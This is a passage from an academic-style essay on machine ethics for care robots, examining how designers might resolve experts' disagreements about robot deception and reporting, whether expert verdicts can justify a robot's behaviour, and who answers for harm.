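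Anderson and Anderson's premises make this problem hard to avoid. They hold that even basic system choices have an ethical side, since a machine that stays fully awake instead of sleeping uses more energy and wears out sooner. They conclude that a system should weigh its ethically relevant actions against each other at every moment. If going to sleep is an ethical choice, so is staying silent when someone has made a mistake with her medicine. A robot barred from making contested decisions will still follow some default, and whoever sets that default has to justify it.

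Tolmeijer and colleagues make a similar objection to rules that keep a machine from acting when experts disagree. They point out that deciding not to act also has a moral dimension, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows. Keeping a machine from acting also gives up its benefits and does nothing to encourage the conversation that might resolve the disagreement.

One of Anderson and Anderson's two replies is that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. The surveys by Cruz and colleagues give this mixed support. In the text versions, people agreed more about a robot than about a human instructor on whether to deceive the pill sorter, but less on whether to let a child win a board game.

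In Anderson and Anderson's test of GenEth, the ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson think machines are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and they report clearer agreement about medication reminders, search and rescue, and driving. That is encouraging for a robot that only gives reminders, but a companion or care robot deals with frustrated, frightened and confused people, and it cannot always tell in advance when a simple task will become sensitive.

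Their other reply is that GenEth shows exactly where a disagreement lies, so that ethicists can discuss and perhaps resolve it. This is a good reason to use the software before a robot reaches a care home, but it doesn't settle what the robot should do while the discussion continues.

The rule also depends on what counts as agreement. If a three-to-two majority counts as consensus, as it did in the test of GenEth, any odd number of ethicists will reach consensus on every yes-or-no question, and the rule becomes majority voting.

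A better defence would be to argue for the default separately. The argument for telling the truth is good when the tablets are real, because a wrong dose may do permanent damage, while a discouraged learner can try again tomorrow. It is much weaker for a board game. A designer following the Andersons' rule would therefore need to defend a default for each kind of task, and experts could disagree about those defaults too.

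### Settling the question in advance

In Chen and colleagues' architecture, somebody selects an ethical framework before the session, so the experts don't need to agree. A utilitarian robot would praise the woman if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. A Kantian robot would probably tell her the truth, because Kant's ethics is strict about lying. The robot's conduct then has a consistent basis, which staff can explain to her in advance.

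Having the robot follow a single ethical framework only moves the disagreement to the choice of framework. Someone who thinks false encouragement is wrong will object just as much to choosing a framework that permits it. The choice may not settle the case either, because the ethicists in the 2020 surveys were often unsure what a framework implied. Chen and colleagues argue that robots should not follow fixed rules regardless of the situation, and a single framework can be inflexible in the same way. For example, a framework that makes a robot suitably honest about tablets could also make it refuse to let a child win a game.

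Another option is to tune the robot to its institution, with something like Ramanayake and Nallur's character settings. A rehabilitation clinic could prioritize accuracy, while a dementia unit could prioritize comfort. This allows for reasonable differences between institutions, but the severity of dementia varies among residents of the same unit. If the robot uses one setting for all of them, a resident in the early stages may hear false praise that she can easily see through.

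Institutions also have their own interests. Cox and colleagues note that carers sometimes deceive people because they lack resources, and that this is harder to defend. A short-staffed home might choose soothing praise because teaching takes longer. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote love letters for another man. If the setting mainly saves the home money, the woman has a reason to object even if the robot's manner is kind.

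### Voting and averaging

A robot's designers could ask a panel of experts to vote on whether it may give false encouragement. Voting is simple, treats the experts equally and always produces an answer if there are two options and an odd number of voters. However, the answer can depend on whether the experts vote on the verdict or on the reasons for it. Suppose a panel has three members:

| | Would false praise keep her practising? | Would it be acceptable if it did? | May the robot give it? |
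|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Therapist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A robot that stores the majority verdict will tell the truth, but one that stores the majority's answers to the first two questions and draws the conclusion itself will give false praise. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Any program that learns reasons from several people can face it, because combining those reasons can produce a verdict that most of the people reject.

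The panel's first disagreement, over whether false praise keeps learners practising, is factual, so the panel doesn't need to vote on it. If an experiment finds that it does, the therapist should change sides, and the panel will approve of false praise by two to one. If the experiment finds that it doesn't, all three members have the same reason to tell the truth.

A vote also ignores how strongly experts feel. Averaging their ratings takes this into account, but makes the result depend on how they use the scale. If five experts rate false praise at 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1 on a seven-point scale, the average is 3.4, which is below the midpoint of 4 even though three of the five approve. The two low ratings could reflect a serious objection, or they could come from experts who tend to use the ends of a scale.

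Anderson and Anderson suggest that a clause of a principle could have a probability based on the size of the majority behind its training cases, which would keep some of the information that a vote discards. A robot could then follow a clause with unanimous support but ask for help before relying on one with a three-to-two majority. They had not built this into GenEth.

### Weighting theories by confidence

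Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed a method that takes account both of how likely each theory is to be correct and of how much is at stake according to that theory. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a version of it in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The choiceworthiness of an action is how strongly a theory supports doing it. For each action a, the robot calculates the expected choiceworthiness,

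EC(a) = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(a),

where pᵢ is the confidence that theory i is correct, CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of the action according to that theory, and the confidences add up to 1. The robot then does the action with the highest total. The following numbers are invented:

| Theory | Confidence | False praise | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.35 | 6 | 4 |
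| Ethics of care | 0.25 | 5 | 4 |
| Kantian ethics | 0.40 | −10 | 5 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −0.65 | 4.4 |

If each theory has one vote, false praise wins by two to one. If the votes are weighted by confidence, it still wins, by 60% to 40%. But maximising expected choiceworthiness favours correcting her, because the two theories that support false praise prefer it only slightly, while Kantian ethics strongly opposes it.

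This result seems sensible, but it depends on treating a point of utilitarian value as equal to a point of Kantian value. If Kantian ethics gave false praise a score of 3 instead of −10, the totals would be 4.55 for false praise and 4.4 for correction, and the robot would deceive her. Kant's theory doesn't supply such numbers, and utilitarianism provides no way to convert them. One proposed solution is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of values. With only these two options, rescaling makes the gap between their scores the same size under every theory. The method then chooses false praise, as a vote weighted by confidence would.

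Unless the theories' scores are rescaled, an extreme theory can determine what the robot does even if the designer thinks it is almost certainly false. Suppose the designer is 99% confident in a theory that scores false praise two points above the truth, and gives 1% to a theory that scores any lie 1,000 points below the truth. False praise then has an expected gain of 0.99 × 2, or about 2 points, but an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 points, so the robot tells the truth.

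Somebody also has to decide how much confidence to place in each theory. A designer could use the share of ethicists who accept it, but popularity is only a rough guide to truth. The method is probably most useful for checking a panel's reasoning. If a slight change in the numbers changes the robot's choice, the panel knows that its own judgement about weight determines that choice and that it should not present the result as a calculation.

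### Letting stakeholders' norms argue

The methods above mostly combine the conclusions of experts or theories. The Jiminy advisor works with the norms of the people and organisations that have a stake in the robot's conduct, such as the manufacturer, the user and the law. Beishui Liao, who also worked on explanations for the Andersons' robot, designed it with Pere Pardo, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre. It represents each stakeholder's norms in logic, builds arguments from them, and tries three ways of resolving a conflict. In the case of the pill sorter, it might work like this:

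1. It compares the arguments as they stand. The manufacturer's norm is to encourage a frustrated learner, and the care home's is not to mislead residents. If one argument defeats the other, the conflict is over. Here they simply oppose each other.
2. It combines what the stakeholders know. The manufacturer also has a norm against false information when a mistake could cause medical harm, but it doesn't know what is in the box. The care home knows that the box contains tablets for tonight. Together they produce an argument for correcting her that neither could have produced alone.
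3. If the conflict remains, for instance because the box contains sweets, it applies a rule about whose norms take priority in the situation. The rule might give priority to the care home in medical matters and to the learner in matters of teaching style.

The second step is the most attractive part of the design because it can reveal that a conflict came from missing information. A vote between the manufacturer and the care home would have ended in a tie. The advisor can also explain its recommendation by giving the arguments that prevailed.

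The third step raises the original problem again, because someone has to decide whose norms take priority. The woman's family might reject a rule that puts the care home first, and the designers would also have to prevent circular priorities like those that disable the bridge agent. The choice of stakeholders matters too. Danaher regards manufacturers as outsiders to the relationship between a companion robot and its user, and would presumably object to giving the manufacturer an equal say. Finally, each stakeholder has to express its norms precisely enough for a program, which will be easier for a manufacturer with lawyers than for the woman.

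### Asking a person

The robot could also leave the decision to a human, but calling a nurse about every mistake would be impractical. Staff have other work, and if the robot always pauses for advice before giving false praise, the learner will soon recognise that the pause means the praise is false.

A nurse's answer may be no less controversial than the robot's. Cox and colleagues describe "therapeutic lying", in which carers lie to benefit the person they care for. For example, when someone with dementia asks where a dead parent is, a carer might say that the parent will come tomorrow. A nurse who works this way may tell the robot to praise the badly sorted box, and a colleague on the next shift may tell it not to. Deferring to nurses makes it clear who is responsible for the decision, which is valuable, but it also makes the robot's honesty with the learner depend on which nurse is on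 shift.

The robot would do better to ask before the session, starting with the learner. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (2025), a review of research on deception, puts the preferences of people with dementia ahead of the intentions of carers or designers. The robot could ask the woman whether she wants to hear about every mistake immediately or only at the end. If she chooses the end, someone can check the box before she uses it. Her answer would settle most disagreements about how much each concern should count, since she bears the frustration and much of the risk. Asking her helps less if she can't understand the question or forgets that she answered it. Staff and family then have to judge what she would have wanted, and they may disagree too.

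They should also check whether the robot has to choose between a lie and a discouraging correction. It could truthfully say that she has filled twelve compartments correctly and suggest looking at Thursday again. Shim and Arkin didn't test this response. Their honest robot reacted to a wrong answer with a sad gesture, which may have frustrated participants more than the truth did. If honest encouragement keeps people practising just as well, the robot doesn't need the experts to agree about false encouragement.

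## Whether expert judgement can justify a robot's behaviour

Suppose every expert on a care home's panel agrees that the robot should tell the doctor when a resident refuses a heart tablet, and the robot does so. The designers don't need a procedure for settling disagreement, but the resident could still ask why the panel's agreement should count for more than her refusal.

### From approval to obligation

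A survey of experts establishes what they think. "All five ethicists think the robot should tell the doctor" is a fact about five ethicists, and it could be true even if the robot ought to keep quiet. Philosophers usually trace this point to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals moved from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. To make that step here, a designer needs an extra premise:

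1. The experts judge that the robot should tell the doctor.
2. These experts are usually right about such matters.
3. So the robot should probably tell the doctor.

More surveys cannot supply the second premise, because they would only show what more people think.

Génova, Moreno and González (2023), in *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?*, find the same gap in machines that learn ethics by imitation. A program can learn chess by copying grandmasters, without any information about the aim of the game. But chess players become grandmasters by winning, and ethics has no comparable measure of success. Anyone who surveys people about right and wrong will also want to leave out sadists, and so applies an ethical standard before collecting any answers. The Georgia Tech team's rule of asking only professors who taught ethics also assumes something about who judges well, although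 it looks more neutral. On this argument, it can still be worth asking experts, but designers remain responsible for their own moral judgement about whom to trust.

### Ethical by luck

Taylor Olson, who helped build the program that learns norms from English sentences, has since criticised this whole approach. *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics* (Olson, 2022) begins with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cancer" and had also said that it loved feminism. Microsoft withdrew it the day it was released. A system that learns only from what people tell it will hold correct moral beliefs if its teachers do, but philosophers call this epistemic luck, because the system would have adopted the opposite beliefs just as easily.

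GenEth has the same weakness, although its teachers are ethicists. It infers from each verdict whether the robot should minimise or maximise a feature such as harm. Suppose an ethicist reversed every verdict and accepted whatever duties the program inferred. Each stored case would contain the same numbers, because the reversed verdicts and the reversed duties cancel out. GenEth would learn the same clauses, but for a robot that maximises harm. Its check for contradictions would not detect this, since the reversed verdicts are as consistent as the originals, so only the person who reviews the inferred duties could prevent it.

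Olson's remedy is to give the machine some moral first principles that no later testimony can override, such as the worth of a human being. The machine would then try to connect each norm it learns to one of these principles. If the connection succeeds, the norm counts as moral knowledge. If the norm rests only on what people say or do, like wearing a suit to a meeting, it remains a belief about convention. Olson proposes a test for this ability, adapted from questionnaires that psychologists have used to study how children tell morality from convention:

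1. Train the system on correct verdicts about both kinds of norm, for example about hitting someone with a bat and wearing shorts to a funeral.
2. Ask it whether each act is permissible, and why. It may answer "uncertain".
3. Train it again on reversed verdicts and invented exceptions, such as permission to harm people in a coffee shop.
4. Repeat the questions. The verdicts about conventions should have changed, and the moral ones should not.

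A program that weighs sentences only by how many people say them would fail the last step of the test. But a robot programmed with a bad principle would resist persuasion just as well as one programmed with a good principle, so the test relies on whoever wrote the "correct" verdicts. Olson recognises that if first principles hold because the programmers say so, the programmers take God's place in the theory that right actions are right because God commands them. Olson responds by keeping the principles so abstract that they depend little on any one society, but does not consider the objection resolved.

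Abstract principles leave most of a care robot's decisions open. "Do not harm people" rules out restraining a resident by force, but it does not settle whether a fourth reminder to take a painkiller is harmful. Fixed norms can therefore protect residents from the worst teachers' feedback, but the robot will still depend on somebody's judgement for its other decisions.

### Verdicts as evidence

A defender of expert feedback can reply that the experts' verdicts are evidence of what is right and don't have to make it right. A nurse who learns from a good thermometer that a patient has a fever is not right merely by luck, even though a broken thermometer would have misled her. A robot that follows reliable ethicists is in a similar position. This is the best answer to Olson, but it succeeds only if the ethicists are in fact reliable.

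Agreement among experts is not enough to show that they are reliable. If five experts each have an independent 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority is right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so the robot would do better to follow a single expert. The designer cannot tell from the votes alone which case applies. Experts who trained in the same way may also share mistakes, in which case enlarging the panel improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent.

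The reply also works only if there is a moral truth that the verdicts can be evidence of. A designer who doubts this could still value the panel as a way to reach terms that everyone can accept. But then the residents are the people who most need to accept the terms, and training in ethics gives no one a special right to agree on their behalf.

A nurse can check a thermometer in melting ice, which has a known temperature. Researchers can't check experts' moral judgements this way, because no verdict is accepted as correct by every critic, but they can still look for faults indirectly. A thermometer is unreliable if its reading depends on which patient the nurse measured first, whatever the true temperatures are. Similarly, an expert's judgement is unreliable if it depends on the order in which the expert considers the cases.

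### Are ethicists better judges?

In a well-known 1972 article, Peter Singer argued that moral philosophers should reach sound moral conclusions more often than other people because they practise spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts, and can spend their working day gathering information and thinking about moral problems. C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer had denied that philosophers had any such authority. Even if Singer is right, these advantages depend partly on time and information, and an ethicist who reads one paragraph about a patient in an online questionnaire has little of either.

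Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments on matters such as voting, eating meat and answering students' emails. The ethicists had somewhat stricter views on some issues but did not clearly behave better on any. This is a reason not to use ethicists as models for a robot that is supposed to imitate a virtuous person, but it hardly counts against using their verdicts, since a person can give good advice and ignore it.

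The most direct evidence about experts' moral verdicts comes from experiments with variants of the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order in which people read such cases affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as those of two comparison groups. People who read about pushing first were more likely to rate the two actions as morally equal.

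The order even affected which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had read about the side track first, and 46% if they had read about pushing first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to push answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a doctorate in philosophy and a specialism or competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

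Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a larger experiment that was better suited to detecting an effect of expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, including 104 professors specialising in ethics, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Some participants read a version of the trolley problem in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor, instead of the version in which the victim is pushed.

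The researchers also tested framing. In one scenario, a disease is expected to kill 800 people. A safe programme saves 200 of them, while a gamble has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of survivors is 200 for both options. Some participants read the same options described in terms of deaths.

| Share of respondents | One version | Other version |
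|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 79% (wording about deaths) | 32% (wording about people saved) |
| Non-philosophers who chose the gamble | 83% (wording about deaths) | 43% (wording about people saved) |
| Ethics specialists who rated the trolley cases alike | 56% (pushing or dropping first) | 26% (side track first) |
| Other philosophers who rated the trolley cases alike | 52% (pushing or dropping first) | 42% (side track first) |

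The researchers assigned the wordings at random, so the 47-percentage-point gap implies that the wording determined the choice of roughly half the philosophers or more. The ethics specialists seem more sensitive to order than their colleagues, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took but reduced neither effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or expertise on these very problems, were no less affected.

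One of the earlier results did not recur in 2015, when the order of the cases made no detectable difference to whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% against 62%). Horvath and Wiegmann's preregistered study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, is also slightly more favourable to philosophers. It tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. By the usual standard of significance, philosophers were susceptible only to a disease scenario like the one above. Laypeople were also swayed by whether a question about diverting a shark mentioned the five swimmers saved or the fisherman killed. Yet the overall effect was not significantly smaller in philosophers, and Horvath and Wiegmann concede that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests. They add that only experiments can show where philosophers will have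 an advantage.

None of these experiments was about care, and ethicists may judge a patient's refusal of a tablet more consistently than a case about a runaway boxcar. But GenEth could make an order effect permanent. If an ethicist changes a new verdict to make it consistent with an earlier one, as people did after reading about pushing first, the robot's principle will depend on which case came first. A designer can guard against this with little effort by giving different ethicists the cases in different orders and wordings. If "protect the patient by telling the doctor" gets a different verdict from "report the patient to the doctor", the robot should not rely on either verdict.

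### How far philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the largest recent survey of philosophers' opinions. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited in 2020, 1,785 completed the survey, including 358 who specialised in normative ethics. The percentages below include both respondents who accept a view and those who lean towards it. The remaining respondents gave other answers, and respondents could support more than one moral theory.

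| Question | Most popular answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Which moral theory? | Virtue ethics, 37% | Deontology, 32%; consequentialism, 31% |
| Moral realism (there are objective moral facts)? | Yes, 62% | No, 26% |
| Does morality rest on general principles? | Yes, 55% | No, 34% |
| Divert the trolley to save five? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Push a man off a bridge to save five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
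| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
| Is first-trimester abortion permissible? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |

If exactly one of the three moral theories is correct, at least 63% of these philosophers do not accept it. Designers should therefore not treat the profession as a reliable guide to which theory a robot should follow. Bourget and Chalmers say that such surveys could guide us to the truth only if philosophy tends to converge on it, and they do not claim that it does.

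Philosophers agree more about some practical questions than about theory, which gives modest support to collecting verdicts on cases. But the survey did not ask about patients who refuse medicine. About a third of respondents doubt that morality rests on general principles, so they might reject GenEth's method even if they agreed with all its verdicts.

Bioethicists work closer to clinical care. In *Bioethicists Today*, Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024) report a survey of 824 US bioethicists, whose views differ from the public's in important ways. For example, they are more likely to think abortion permissible and less likely to approve of paying organ donors. They could be right on both counts. A bigger worry is that the field is far less diverse than the American population, and even less diverse than other academic disciplines. Pierson, quoted by the trade journalist Kusterbeck, argues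 that a homogeneous field lacks some of the experience it needs and loses legitimacy when it shapes practices that affect everyone. If few ethicists have ever depended on a carer to get dressed, they may all underestimate how bad it feels to be reported by a robot.

### Whether care workers have a better claim

Unlike ethicists, care workers get feedback. They find out whether a missed dose made someone ill and whether a fourth reminder ended in an argument. This makes them better judges of what will happen, which a care robot's designers need to know.

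However, experts get better feedback on some outcomes than on others. A nurse who talks a reluctant patient into taking a tablet will see the patient's blood pressure fall, but may never learn that the patient felt bullied. Years of experience could therefore teach someone to give health too much weight and autonomy too little. Professional experience does not reliably protect people from framing effects either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible than students to the wording of the disease problem.

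Care workers also have a stake in the answer. A robot that alerts them to every refusal adds to their work, while one that coaxes residents into compliance reduces it. Staff who worry about being blamed for an accident may prefer a robot that reports everything. These interests are legitimate, but they are not the resident's. A care worker who depends on the home for wages may also hesitate to tell the robot's developers that a convenient practice is wrong. Ethicists are not necessarily more independent, since the robot's manufacturer may be paying them. Designers could ask care workers mainly about the consequences of the robot's behaviour, and ask residents how much those consequences matter to them.

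### Seven troubles with robots that follow norms

A care worker's judgement often reflects what everyone on the ward expects. The philosophers Tom Coggins and Steffen Steinert argue that many robotics researchers treat meeting such expectations as good behaviour that a robot should learn. But people often conform to expectations they do not endorse, so a robot that complies with norms can do harm. Coggins and Steinert describe seven ways this can happen. They do not examine expert feedback as a separate method, but it would reduce some of these problems and worsen others.

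| Trouble | Example | Likely effect of expert feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Biased norms, which suit one group and wrong another | A receptionist robot asks all visitors to remove face coverings, including religious ones | Worse if the experts have similar backgrounds |
| Paternalism | A robot ignores commands that contain swear words | Usually worse |
| Tyranny of the majority | A robot follows a norm that 51% want and 49% reject | Better if the experts defend minorities |
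| Pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately reject a norm but think others support it | Students drink heavily because they assume their friends approve | Better if people answer privately |
| Paths of least resistance, in which habit preserves a norm that people reject | Staff who believe in equality choose a male voice for a robot that gives orders | Better with outside ethicists, worse with the ward's own staff |
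| Outdated norms | A robot goes on offering handshakes during a pandemic | Worse if nobody reviews the stored verdicts |
| Norm change caused by technology | People used to commanding voice assistants become curt with each other | Little change |

Paternalism is the most serious of these problems for expert feedback. Coggins and Steinert start from the liberal principle that people may run their own lives as long as they do not harm others. On this view, deciding for someone can wrong them even if it makes them happier. Expert feedback lets a few experts decide how a robot will treat residents who never chose those experts. A resident may have no say over the robot on the ward, whereas someone who dislikes a companion robot at home can switch it off.

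Experts can reduce the problem by choosing rules that leave residents free to make the decisions they care about, even though the residents still have no vote on those rules. For example, a robot that followed MedEthEx's rule of accepting every fully autonomous refusal would interfere less than many relatives do.

Outsiders can help identify norms that persist through habit or pluralistic ignorance. Every nurse on a ward might privately dislike waking residents at six and assume that the others insist on it. A robot that learned by watching them would also wake everyone at six, making the norm look more popular than it is. An ethicist who interviewed the nurses one by one could discover that none of them wants it. Coggins and Steinert similarly recommend asking people in discussions whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because they think others expect them to. They also recommend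 including marginalised groups in the design and updating the robot as norms change.

Experts can help least with norms that the robot itself changes, because they give most of their judgements before it arrives. Patients may have to learn that a robot with a nurse's manner cannot increase their painkillers, and nurses may have to learn not to leave patients alone with it for long. Over the years, people may come to accept care from a machine as good enough. Coggins and Steinert still encourage research on robots that follow norms, but they argue against assuming that such robots will behave well.

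### The case against moral machines

Some philosophers think robots should not make moral decisions at all, however good the experts they learn from. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents, machines that make their own moral decisions, and found none convincing. They argue that preventing harm is a matter of safe design, and that a machine can work in a morally sensitive place without reasoning about morality. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academic research continues. On their view, a care home could decide which refusals the robot reports, and the robot would only carry out that decision.

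Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied that there are strong reasons to keep developing such machines responsibly. They want to replace the general question with narrower ones about which kind of machine is appropriate, where, and for what purpose. This seems right for social robots. A tablet dispenser with one user can follow a list of instructions, and a theory of prima facie duties would add little benefit and more ways to fail, but a companion that talks all day with dozens of people will meet conflicts that nobody listed. As the Andersons argue, leaving ethics out of its design would not make its choices neutral.

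Amanda Sharkey sees some value in research on ethical robots but thinks it is more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral understanding. Intuition Robotics does this to some extent by describing ElliQ as unsuitable for people with severe cognitive impairment. But a user who was clear-headed when the robot arrived may later develop dementia, and the robot will then be in a situation that demands moral understanding unless somebody notices and takes it away.

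Robert Sparrow argues that a moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of whoever makes it. A nurse who has sat with dying patients can say "let her refuse" with an authority that a robot repeating the words would lack. In his view, machines could at best produce a shallow imitation of ethics. Génova and colleagues similarly hold that ethics includes the wish to be a good person, and that nobody should treat a person as "a vector of numbers". The Andersons' robot comes close to doing this by using tuples of duty values.

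These are good reasons not to take moral advice from a robot or admire its character, but weaker reasons not to program it to leave a resident alone when she asks. Génova and colleagues accept that robots may learn to do the right thing and say it is important that they do. A robot can carry out a considerate decision without understanding it, as long as the person who made the decision understands it and will answer for it.

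### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a resident refuses a blood-pressure tablet. The robot records the refusal without raising an alarm, as an ethicist has approved for such cases, and the resident has a stroke overnight. The robot cannot be sorry or make amends, and Génova and colleagues note that academics and many governments reject holding AI systems accountable. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Their makers can no longer fully predict what the machines will do, so blaming anyone may seem unfair.

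In robots that learn from experts, the difficulty is usually that too many people contributed:

- The ethicist judged a written case, which may have described a healthier patient.
- The developers chose the ethicist, the features of each case and the method of applying the verdict to new ones.
- The care home chose the robot's settings and decided to rely on it at night.
- A member of staff may have entered the wrong estimate of how dangerous a missed dose would be.

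The ethicist, the developers and the care home can each blame someone else, and "an ethicist approved it" is a particularly convenient excuse for a company or a care home. The ethicist is responsible for giving a careless verdict on the case as described, but the developers chose to use that verdict for a different patient, and the home chose to leave the robot unsupervised. The professors in the 2020 surveys on deception are even less responsible, because they only said what a named theory would recommend.

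How easily an investigator could trace a robot's behaviour to its source depends on the design. With GenEth and the medication robot, an investigator could trace it to particular verdicts. With the Georgia Tech architecture, they could trace it only to a random draw, because nobody decided that this particular learner should hear a lie. With a language model, there may be no reliable way to trace it.

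Developers could make the task easier by storing each verdict with the expert's name, the description the expert read and a review date. The experts should know that a robot will act on their answers. Before the robot starts work, a named manager should accept responsibility for its settings and have the power to change them or switch the robot off. After the stroke, that manager would have to explain to the family why it was reasonable to accept this resident's refusal. The ethicist's approval might help show that the home had taken advice, but it would not replace that explanation.
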